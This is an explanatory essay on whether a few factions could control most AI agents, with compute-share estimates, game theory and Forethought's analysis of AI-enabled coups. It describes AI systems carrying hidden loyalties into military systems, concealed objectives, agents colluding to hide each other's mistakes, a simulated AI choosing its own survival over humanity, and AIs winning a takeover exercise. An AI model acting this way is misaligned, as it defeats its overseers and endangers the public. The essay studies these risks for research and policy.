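# Control of AI agents by a few factions: the risk of domination and the prospects for cooperation

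## What does it mean for a few factions to control most AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Companies, governments and individuals already delegate work to agents, and a few organisations or people may come to control most of the world's agents. Two bodies of work are relevant to this possibility. One concerns power concentration, in which a small group gains largely unchecked power over everyone else. The other uses game theory to study how agents acting for competing parties behave towards each other.

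The controller of a set of agents is the person or organisation whose instructions and training choices decide what those agents pursue. Game theorists call the controller a "principal". A faction is a controller together with all the agents that pursue that controller's goals. A pensioner with one digital assistant is a faction in this sense, and so is a company running fifty million agents. A world is multipolar when several factions hold comparable power.

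### Copies and interests

The number of agents is a poor guide to the number of factions, because software is easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats it as a basic fact about AI systems that a developer can pay the very large cost of training once and spread it over millions of running instances. Human employees have their own interests, so an employer who wants a million of them to do something unpopular has to pay, persuade or frighten many of them. A million copies with the same training and the same orders may have no separate interests, and if the training has worked, they can bargain, compete or fight as one party.

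In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described a future he expects, using round numbers for illustration. Suppose one to five companies lead the field, and each runs a million copies of each of its best one to three AIs. There would then be millions of agents but only about ten "minds", and the values of those ten would direct nearly everything.

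Copies with a common goal may still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, as distinct from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A controller with a million agents therefore has a single set of interests but may pursue them rather clumsily.

Conversely, copies of one model can serve opposed interests. An operator usually gives an agent its standing instructions in a text called the system prompt. If one copy has a prompt to sell a house for as much as possible and another has a prompt to buy that house cheaply, the two will haggle, even though they are identical software. We therefore have to count controllers rather than copies or models.

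### A tabletop exercise

The most concrete picture of a world with a few large factions comes from an AI Futures tabletop exercise, in which people played governments, companies and other actors in an unfolding crisis. Kwa, who took part, described it in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong. The exercise began about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It assumed that China's leadership was competent, deeply worried about AI, and unwilling to accept either human extinction or American dominance. The other human players represented the leading AI companies, the AI safety community and Europe, and behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to behave. One player acted for the AI systems and drew their goals from a distribution that included goals that matched human wishes, goals that conflicted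 with them, and mixtures of the two.

The AIs won easily. In an earlier game Kwa played, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. China could not get a pause in the later game because it had little to offer the American side, which was ahead and did not care about the risk of an AI takeover.

According to a reply under Kwa's post, evidently from one of the game's organisers, the game had thousands or millions of AI factions of similar capability, but the top five held something like 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The agents in OpenAI's data centres made up 20% of all AIs at the start and a little over 50% at one point in play. They ran on essentially the same system prompt, perhaps with a few variants designed to work together smoothly for the company's goals. The commenter concluded that one could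 treat the world as having one to four AI factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble and raise warnings but had little power.

The 20% was a starting assumption, the rise past 50% happened in one run, and the 90% was the organiser's rough description, so none of these figures is a measurement. The conclusion that the small factions hardly mattered also partly reflects the game's format. The general public had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the game, and the organiser reported that the public's agents did not change the outcome much, though they might have if there had been a pause. But players around a table cannot act out a million separate goals, so the small factions had less chance to surprise anyone than they would in reality.

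Another reader of the thread disagreed that a few factions would control most agents. This reader thought that most of an agent's goals come from its prompt, and that the underlying model's training mainly limits what it will do. Since anyone with access can write a prompt, the reader expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals and identical intelligence, and considered one to four far too few. The organiser replied that the largest block of agents would all be working from one company's prompt.

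Much of this disagreement depends on how the big data centres are used. If a company rents most of its capacity to customers who set their own goals, the agents on its machines belong to many small factions, but if it keeps the capacity for its own projects, they belong to one. A company that rents out capacity can also take it back by withdrawing access. In one phase of the game, the most advanced model was not on public release, and a single AI with nearly half the world's compute was far ahead of the rest.

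### What a controller may hold, and what it may lack

Whether a company that rents out its agents controls them depends on what control means. It can mean at least four powers: owning the model and the machines, giving the agents their instructions, training them, and being able to shut them down. One organisation can hold all four, but in ordinary commerce they tend to be divided. For example, a developer trains and owns a model, a bank pays for access and writes the prompt, and a cloud company owns the computers. Normally, the agents handling the bank's loans pursue the bank's goals, and the bank controls them. But in a dispute, the cloud company could stop them within minutes, and the developer could retrain the model so that it no longer followed certain orders.

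Kwa's game included a dispute of roughly this kind. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt. The AI systems were somewhat inclined to follow OpenAI's published specification of model behaviour, and they put principles such as human rights ahead of obedience to the system prompt. Whoever controlled the computers and the prompt had considerable power over the agents, though training had already fixed some of what the agents would refuse.

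Theft separates the powers more completely. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies had said Chinese intelligence had probably already penetrated their firms and could take what it really wanted. This claim rests on his account of private conversations. If the weights were stolen, the thief could instruct and retrain its own copy, while the original developer would still legally own the model but could not shut down the stolen copy. A developer that publishes its weights also gives up the ability to shut down other people's copies.

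Training an AI also gives a developer less control than it seems to, because the developer can choose the data and the rewards and still not get the values it wanted. Kokotajlo said that nobody at present decides the values of his ten minds, because the technical problem remains unsolved. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes another exercise connected with Kokotajlo's team, in which Adler played the AI character and a dice roll set its values. The roll required the AI to choose its own survival over the good of humanity when the two conflicted. Dice are a fair way to represent ignorance about an AI's values, but the result is not evidence of how likely those values are.

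An agent that pursues goals no person gave it has no controller in the sense used here, even if a company owns it and pays for its electricity. The organiser of the game counted "AI factions/goals", and some of those goals may have been the AIs' own, so the figures may not match the number of controllers.

Kwa took one lesson of the game to be that humans can also lose control in a less obvious way. Once AIs are good enough at persuasion, everyone who matters strategically needs an AI adviser to keep up. The advisers influence what their users want, and the users may then rewrite the AI's specification to suit the AI. The humans would still formally hold all four powers.

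I would not press the definition of a controller too hard in such cases.

### How many factions are there, in effect?

If most of the agents belong to a few large factions and the rest to thousands of small ones, neither "five" nor "several thousand" describes the situation well. A standard remedy is to weight each faction by its size. Write each faction's share of the total as a fraction s, square every share, add up the squares, and divide one by the sum:

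N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The result, N, is the effective number of factions. With four equal factions, each share is ¼, each square is 1/16, the squares add up to ¼, and N is 4. Squaring shrinks small shares much more than large ones, so tiny factions barely affect N. Economists use the sum of squared shares to judge how concentrated a market is, and political scientists use its inverse to count the parties in a parliament.

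Suppose five factions hold 30, 25, 15, 12 and 8% of all agent capacity, and 1,000 small actors split the remaining 10% equally. The squares of the five large shares are 0.09, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0144 and 0.0064, which sum to 0.1958. Each small actor has a share of 0.0001, and the squares of all 1,000 small shares add only 0.00001. One divided by the total, 0.19581, is about 5.1. By this count, this world of 1,005 factions is about as concentrated as one with five equal factions.

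The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the organiser's "one to four". Suppose that five factions hold 90% and that one of them has half of everything. Even if the other four split their 40% evenly, N comes to only about 3.4. (This treats a share of the AI population as if it were a share of compute and money, which the game did not promise.)

Giving the largest share alongside N is useful because very different distributions can have the same N. One faction with 50% facing a vast crowd of tiny ones gives an N of about 4, and so do four factions with 25% each, but in the first case one faction holds as much as all the others combined. N also depends on what is being counted, since a faction may have many agents but little money, or fewer agents of much higher quality. Alliances change N too. If the two largest factions in the invented example, with 55% between them, began to act as one,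 N would drop from 5.1 to 2.9 even though no agents had changed hands.

### Domination and cooperation

The number of factions doesn't determine whether the large ones can dominate the rest, individually or together, or whether the agents of rival factions will cooperate. Domination depends on more than shares of agents. Whether half of the world's agents are enough to overcome armies, courts and the holders of the other half depends on what the agents can do and how quickly a lead grows.

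The usual starting point for studying cooperation is a simple model called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that factions A and B have each promised not to use their agents to break into the other's computers. Each now decides whether to keep the promise. The numbers in the table are payoffs, which rank the outcomes for each faction based on everything it cares about, with higher numbers being better.

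| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Both breaking the promise is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. It is the only one in this table, since in every other cell at least one faction would gain by switching. This result holds for a single round in which nobody can enforce the promise. Situations like this, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

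In the story, A's and B's agents already do what their controllers want, so making them more loyal would not change any number in the table. Hammond and colleagues point out more generally that aligning AI agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Delegation games, in which several controllers each hand their decisions to an agent, let theorists study loyalty and cooperation separately.

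The table also leaves out everyone except A and B. The same numbers could describe two firms whose agents set prices, where "keeping the promise" means holding prices high and "breaking it" means undercutting. The outcome with 3 each is still the best the two can reach together, but their customers pay higher prices. Cooperation between agents that harms people outside the arrangement is collusion. Hammond and colleagues use the word for cooperation in competitive settings, such as markets, where we do not want agents to cooperate. Here it also covers agents that work together against their own controllers, for instance by hiding each other's mistakes.

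Even the promise not to break into computers could help or harm outsiders. In the invented example, a truce between the two largest factions might spare the other 1,003 a destructive fight, but it might also leave them facing a bloc with 55% of the world's agent capacity.

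## How concentrated is control over AI agents today?

There is no public census of AI agents, so nobody can look up what share of them each controller has. But researchers can estimate who makes, owns and uses the chips that agents run on, and a controller's chips limit how many agents it can run.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model costs money every second. The chips have to hold the weights in memory, keep a record of what the agent has read and done so far, and perform many multiplications for each new word fragment, or token. One set of chips can run several agents at once because the agents share the weights. Once the chips have no memory or speed to spare, adding another agent requires more hardware.

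Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, or "compute". Its unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory or the speed of connections between chips, both of which matter a great deal for agents.

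### From chip makers to agent services

Nvidia dominates chip design. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the total for the five sellers it covers. Google shipped 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei together shipped fewer than 600,000. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a sponsored graphic. Google's position has probably strengthened since, because its partner Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

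Chip manufacturing depends on even fewer companies. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), summarising a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, names ASML in chip-making equipment, TSMC in fabrication and SK Hynix in memory as companies that control chokepoints. Any of the three could slow growth in the number of agents that everyone else can run, but none of them directs what those agents do.

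Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad. The five American companies' capital spending was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

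The companies that develop the leading models are mostly different from the companies that own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory sit inside chip-owning parents but get only part of the parents' machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what each laboratory was using for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

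| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Sellers had delivered roughly 20 million by then, but not all of them had been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a reference figure of 16 million running, which assumes that installation took three months. On that basis, the five laboratories used about 38% of the world's working AI compute. If installation took six months, only 12 million were running and the share was about half.

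The use of AI compute is less concentrated than its ownership. The effective number of owners is at most about nine, while the effective number of users could be as high as 31 if every user outside the five laboratories were tiny. Much of the compute used outside those laboratories runs recommendation systems, image generators and scientific models rather than agents. The remaining agents include those built on open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can run but which trail the best closed models.

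The gap between owners and users may narrow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, assuming investors keep paying. Few other companies can afford to compete. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading general-purpose model now costs, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, set the pace.

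The figures are least informative for the services through which people use agents. The research firm Omdia, as cited in ServerNews' *Капитальные затраты гиперскейлеров в 2026 году вырастут на треть*, found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 66% of the $102.6 billion the world spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. That total includes ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI, so the 66% share is only a rough guide to who could cut off the average business's agents. Investor surveys of which models companies pay for are no better, because a company that pays for a model may run one agent or a hundred thousand.

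### How many agents could run at once?

The number of agents a controller can run at once is its available compute divided by the compute one agent needs. The available compute can come from the table above, and AA-AgentPerf, a recent benchmark from Artificial Analysis, can help estimate the compute per agent. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system to find the largest number of agents the system can sustain while each still responds fast enough.

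An older Nvidia chip, the H200, sustained 1.4 agents in this test, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as NVIDIA states. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit rating as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, and one agent needs 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.71 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025 the sum is then

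1,743,000 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 2.4 million agents.

This is an upper limit because it assumes every chip runs agents. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving its products, so half that number, about 1.2 million, is more realistic.

The result changes in proportion to the compute each agent uses. The next table shows the ceilings if an agent uses ten times as much compute as in the H200 test, or a tenth as much.

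| Whose chips, end of 2025 | 7.1 H100-equivalents per agent | 0.71 per agent | 0.071 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 170,000 | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| OpenAI | 240,000 | 2.4 million | 24 million |
| All five laboratories | 860,000 | 8.6 million | 86 million |
| Whole world (16 million running) | 2.2 million | 22 million | 220 million |

Both ends of this range are plausible. Each agent needs more computing power if the model is much larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if its users want faster answers, or if the agent calls on several others. Better chips reduce the computing power needed. In the same test, Nvidia's newer GB300 sustained 57.5 agents per chip, 41 times as many as the H200. If the GB300 has about 2.5 times the H200's peak arithmetic performance, it ran about 16 times as many agents per H100-equivalent, which is beyond the right-hand column.

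I would be wary of applying that ratio to the whole fleet. Nvidia has a strong incentive to tune its own systems for such a test, and Epoch AI's model of the same two chips finds a much smaller gap. Epoch built an index of how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each request carries a history of 262,000 tokens. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade report, says that one GB300 is worth eight H200s on this index. Even that may overstate the performance of real systems, since the GB300 reached only about half of its modelled throughput when Epoch checked its estimates against Kimi K3, a large Chinese AI model.

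According to the index, the agent capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while their peak arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. Tracking H100-equivalents alone will therefore underestimate how fast the number of agents that can be run is rising. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of agent capacity but 50% of peak arithmetic, so two factions with equal H100-equivalents could differ several-fold in the number of agents they can run if one has older machines. Epoch expects growth to slow because the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, brings a gain of about 2.2 times per chip rather than eight.

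Known agent populations are far below these ceilings. Anthropic said in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal research platform. That is less than 2% of the 1.7 million in the middle column, and the company had more chips by September than it had the previous December. Even if each agent used ten times as much compute, 30,000 would be under a fifth of the ceiling. The figure covers only one platform and excludes the agents that customers run on Anthropic's models, which are probably far more numerous. But it may be more relevant for judging Anthropic as a faction, because those 30,000 agents work on the company's own goals.

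### Karnofsky's argument from the number of copies

Holden Karnofsky counted AI copies in a similar way in his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them, since numbers might be enough. He imagined that around 2036 a developer would train one system able to do nearly any intellectual task a person can do remotely from a computer. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that training would take about 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

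Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, so the machines that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google and over 5% of the world's working-age population. He considered this only the start. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and do research that let each machine run more of them.

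We can now replace some of Karnofsky's guesses with measured quantities. Nvidia rates the H100 at a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so one H100 would run about 20 copies if each needs as much computing power as he assumed. The 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 would run about 320 million copies, almost exactly his figure, and OpenAI's share of them would run about 35 million. He had expected one developer to have as much computing power in 2036 as the whole world had ten years earlier.

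His estimate of the compute needed to run an agent has also held up fairly well. In the benchmark test, one agent on an H200 took up about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second of peak capacity, 14 times his estimate. On a GB300 it took up a little under 10¹⁴, which is close to his estimate. But the agents in that test were writing software with a 2026 model, while he assumed an agent that could do the work of any skilled remote worker. If that agent needs a far larger model, his estimate is too low.

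The supply of chips limits his feedback loop more now than it did in 2022. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, and a faction that wants to grow faster has to outbid others for them. More efficient software could still multiply the number of agents that existing chips can run.

Karnofsky was writing about AIs that have their own goals and coordinate against humanity. He dismissed the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and so keep each other in check, because a balance among humans doesn't help if all the AIs are on the same side. The objection is much stronger if agents are loyal to whoever controls them. If OpenAI's 35 million copies serve OpenAI and another 285 million serve other people, whether any one controller can dominate depends less on the total than on how the agents are distributed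 and whether they obey.

### Who can do what to an agent

The chip shares above don't show how concentrated control over agents is, because the bank in the earlier example controlled its loan agents without owning any chips. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it is relative to who is in control and at what level. By this definition, being able to switch an agent off is not enough to control it, though it may be enough to stop someone else from controlling it.

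| Party | What it can do | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer | Set the agents' tasks and write their instructions | Retrain a closed model, or keep it running if the supplier refuses |
| Model developer | Train the model, set its limits, withdraw access | Run it without chips, which it often rents |
| Chip owner | Stop the machines, or give them to another tenant | Change the goals of a tenant's agents |
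| Government | Order, forbid, seize or block exports within its reach | Operate the systems without skilled staff or cooperation |

These positions overlap when one company's models run on another's computers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's agents on those machines pursue goals set by Anthropic or its customers, but a direct competitor owns the building. Microsoft, by contrast, runs OpenAI's models on its own computers for its own cloud customers. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines. Epoch AI estimates that counting this business as OpenAI's would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute.

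A contract normally keeps each party from using its power against the others, and a supplier that cut off a large customer would lose billions in revenue. That restraint is weaker in a crisis, when the supplier may have more at stake than that revenue.

Governments can change the rules for every company. When the United States tightened its export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official sales to China paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute. Most AI compute is also on US soil. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimated share owned by Chinese companies is lower, at 5%, possibly because it was calculated with a different method and leaves out smuggled chips. Location is probably a better measure than ownership of who could seize or shut down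 agents in an emergency.

A state's power over a company at home has legal limits. The investment commentator Heffernan (2026) reports in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* that Anthropic is fighting in court against the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. The dispute shows that a government can penalise a developer without owning any chips, and that the developer may be able to resist, at least while courts remain independent. The five chip owners and five leading laboratories could therefore amount to fewer independent powers than their number suggests, because nearly all are subject to the same government.

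### How experts rate the danger

We cannot tell from market shares how much harm to expect. The largest recent survey of specialists on that question is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts answered anonymously, saw each other's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

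The study covered 24 risks. For each risk within their own expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or rights on the scale of a civilisation. These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments carried on as they were:

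| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The differences among the top risks are too small to rank them, but power centralisation is clearly among the highest. It also seemed harder to reduce than some of the others. When participants assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics but only to 11% for power centralisation. In a separate question open to the whole panel, 23.5% put power centralisation among their three greatest concerns, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

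The 18% covers a broader risk than a faction seizing power by 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, so a participant who expected a few companies to become very rich could rate it highly without expecting anyone to lose the right to vote. The $100 billion threshold is also low for a technology of this size. The scale put "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths, although the researchers acknowledge that it might belong with a hundred million deaths.

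The choice of participants may also push the numbers up. They were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some participants had nominated themselves, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Power centralisation was among the risks on which the panel disagreed most, because there is no historical rate to start from.

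The panel agreed that ordinary users of AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. Across the 24 risks, it assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to governments and developers of general-purpose models, and comparatively little to the companies that supply chips, data and cloud computing. Five companies own 71% of the compute and could switch off most of the world's agents, so I think the panel probably assigned them too little responsibility.

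## Could a small group with loyal AI agents take over a country?

Most arguments that AI could let a few people take over a country start from the fact that rulers cannot govern alone. A president who wants to shut down a newspaper needs police officers to enter the building, clerks to draft the order and a judge to let it stand. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, presents the argument most fully, in roughly the following steps.

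1. Even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running.
2. These people can refuse, stall, leak, resign or strike, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing.
3. Sufficiently capable AI agents, some of them controlling robots, could do the same work.
4. A controller could make those agents obey in cases where people would not.

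If all four hold, a ruler who replaces people with agents removes an unplanned limit on power. Laws against coups would still exist, but they also depend on people to enforce them.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many willing people. Forethought considers agents much more capable than those of 2025, better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. It thinks the danger is much greater if a single company leads the field, but its report does not assume that one does, or that the country is a democracy to begin with.

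### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Heads of state and company bosses have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, and they have the authority to press for obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this point, but the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations they will carry out an illegal order.

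Such robots might even be legal in the United States. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson told Daniel Filan that he thinks the Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control over the armed forces, but that its framers did not foresee a robot army. He could not be confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one.

Agents may also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while working for someone else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary, though an official, an employee or a foreign government could also try to secure such loyalty. The danger grows once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because one generation could then pass the loyalty to the next with few people watching. Systems with this loyalty could eventually reach the army.

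Researchers have already trained models with concealed objectives, but the report describes their deception as basic and easy to discover. It is unclear whether concealment or detection will improve faster. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Hadshar, gives some grounds for optimism, because testers can try a model in a huge range of situations, examine its internal workings and search its training data for traces of concealed objectives. But these methods only help auditors who have enough access and whose own AI is not far behind the company's.

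A few people could also gain sole use of the most capable agents. Fewer organisations could have these agents if costs keep rising or a government merges the leading laboratories into one national project. Within an organisation, many employees now use the best models because they need them for research. Once agents do the research, access may be limited to executives.

Companies also have good reasons to restrict dangerous models. In 2026 Anthropic initially withheld Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release. It gave access to selected firms, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This was a reasonable precaution, but it let one company decide which others could use the model to prepare for attacks.

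Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. A chief executive whose research agents are openly loyal needs fewer human accomplices to give later systems a hidden loyalty. A president with sole use of the best political adviser has a better chance of getting the legislature to allow loyal robots.

### Routes to power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and adds that AI could help with coups of the ordinary kind.

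| Route | Who could take it | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Orders down a flawed chain of command | A head of state or senior officer | Autonomous forces that obey one person |
| Hidden loyalty in military systems | Most likely the head of an AI company | Autonomous forces that depend on that company's AI |
| Hacking of military systems | A small group with by far the best hacking agents | Autonomous forces with weaknesses in common |
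| Secret build-up of new weapons | A head of state, a general or a company boss | Automated weapons research and factories |
| Conventional coup, or gradual removal of checks | A head of state or a group of officers | Superior political strategy, or loyal agents in government |

Orders, hidden loyalties and hacking only work if the army has already deployed fully autonomous weapons, but secretly building a private army does not require this. At present nobody can build one unnoticed, because it takes many people a long time and some of them will talk. In the report's example, the chief executive of a company with an automated workforce and a huge number of robot factories uses the factories to make weapons when the government tries to break the company up.

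The conventional routes to power don't require robots. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Elected leaders have also dismantled the checks on their own power step by step, which political scientists call backsliding. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Cheap AI agents would help such a leader use the many legal powers that governments rarely use because they lack the staff. A ministry with a million agents could investigate every opponent for every minor offence.

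Davidson thinks a president has an easier task than a company in some respects. A president can demand loyal agents openly, with a claim to legal authority, and would not need a brilliant AI strategist to see that controlling all the military robots is useful. Davidson considers it much less clear whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a president.

A company already has the access, but it must keep its agents' loyalty hidden, perhaps for years, and someone may invent a better test for hidden loyalty in the meantime. Its influence must also survive in enough of the army's AI systems. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised systems in complicated combinations, rather than one chatbot in charge of every drone, with contractors and security staff checking the designs. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to overthrow the government that buys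 them. He attributes this to manufacturers' need for soldiers and to the number of competing suppliers, and advanced AI could change both.

He is most pessimistic about countries such as China and Russia, where the executive has already completed half or more of the steps.

### The slower route

Ordinary people could also lose their influence without a coup. 80,000 Hours argues that large undertakings have needed many people who find the work at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If agents can replace most of these workers, a small group can carry out large projects without their agreement, and the money that used to go to wages goes to whoever owns the agents. About half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, currently pays for human labour.

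The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political sources of power. These are partly independent, so a powerful FBI official may find it hard to become rich or famous. But people can use one kind of power to gain another, and automation weakens ordinary people's position in several kinds at once.

Economic power moves from workers to the owners of capital, who are far fewer. Competition between AI companies does not prevent this, since it only determines whether the profits go to laboratories, chip makers or the firms that use the agents. Military power moves away from soldiers if drones replace them. Ideological power moves towards whoever runs the systems that recommend, advise and persuade. The people who gain these kinds of power can turn them into political power through lobbying, campaign money or the threat of force.

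The tax system also pushes governments in this direction. A government that relies on income tax needs healthy, educated workers, but one that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to care what voters want. Oil states are the usual comparison. Elections may continue, but 80,000 Hours suggests that they could be too infrequent to matter if the economy changes beyond recognition between votes.

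This could happen even if no faction pulls ahead of its rivals, in a multipolar world where every faction replaces its workers.

The economic step is the most doubtful. Earlier machines destroyed jobs but also made the remaining human work more valuable, and new kinds of work appeared. People may keep some bargaining power through professions that the law reserves for humans, or through care and other services where customers prefer a person. Voters could also tax the owners of AI while their votes still count. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that it matters whether democracy comes first. The 80,000 Hours profile accepts that existing institutions might adjust in this way, but mainly warns that they will not have enough time.

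### How much force would a coup need?

The sudden routes need robots or people at some point, because software cannot physically arrest anyone. Forethought concedes that building robots able to match humans at all tasks will take significant technical progress. For price, it relies on Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour after a large expansion of production. This estimate supports only a small part of the third premise, because cheap robots are of little use if they cannot do things like climb a staircase under fire.

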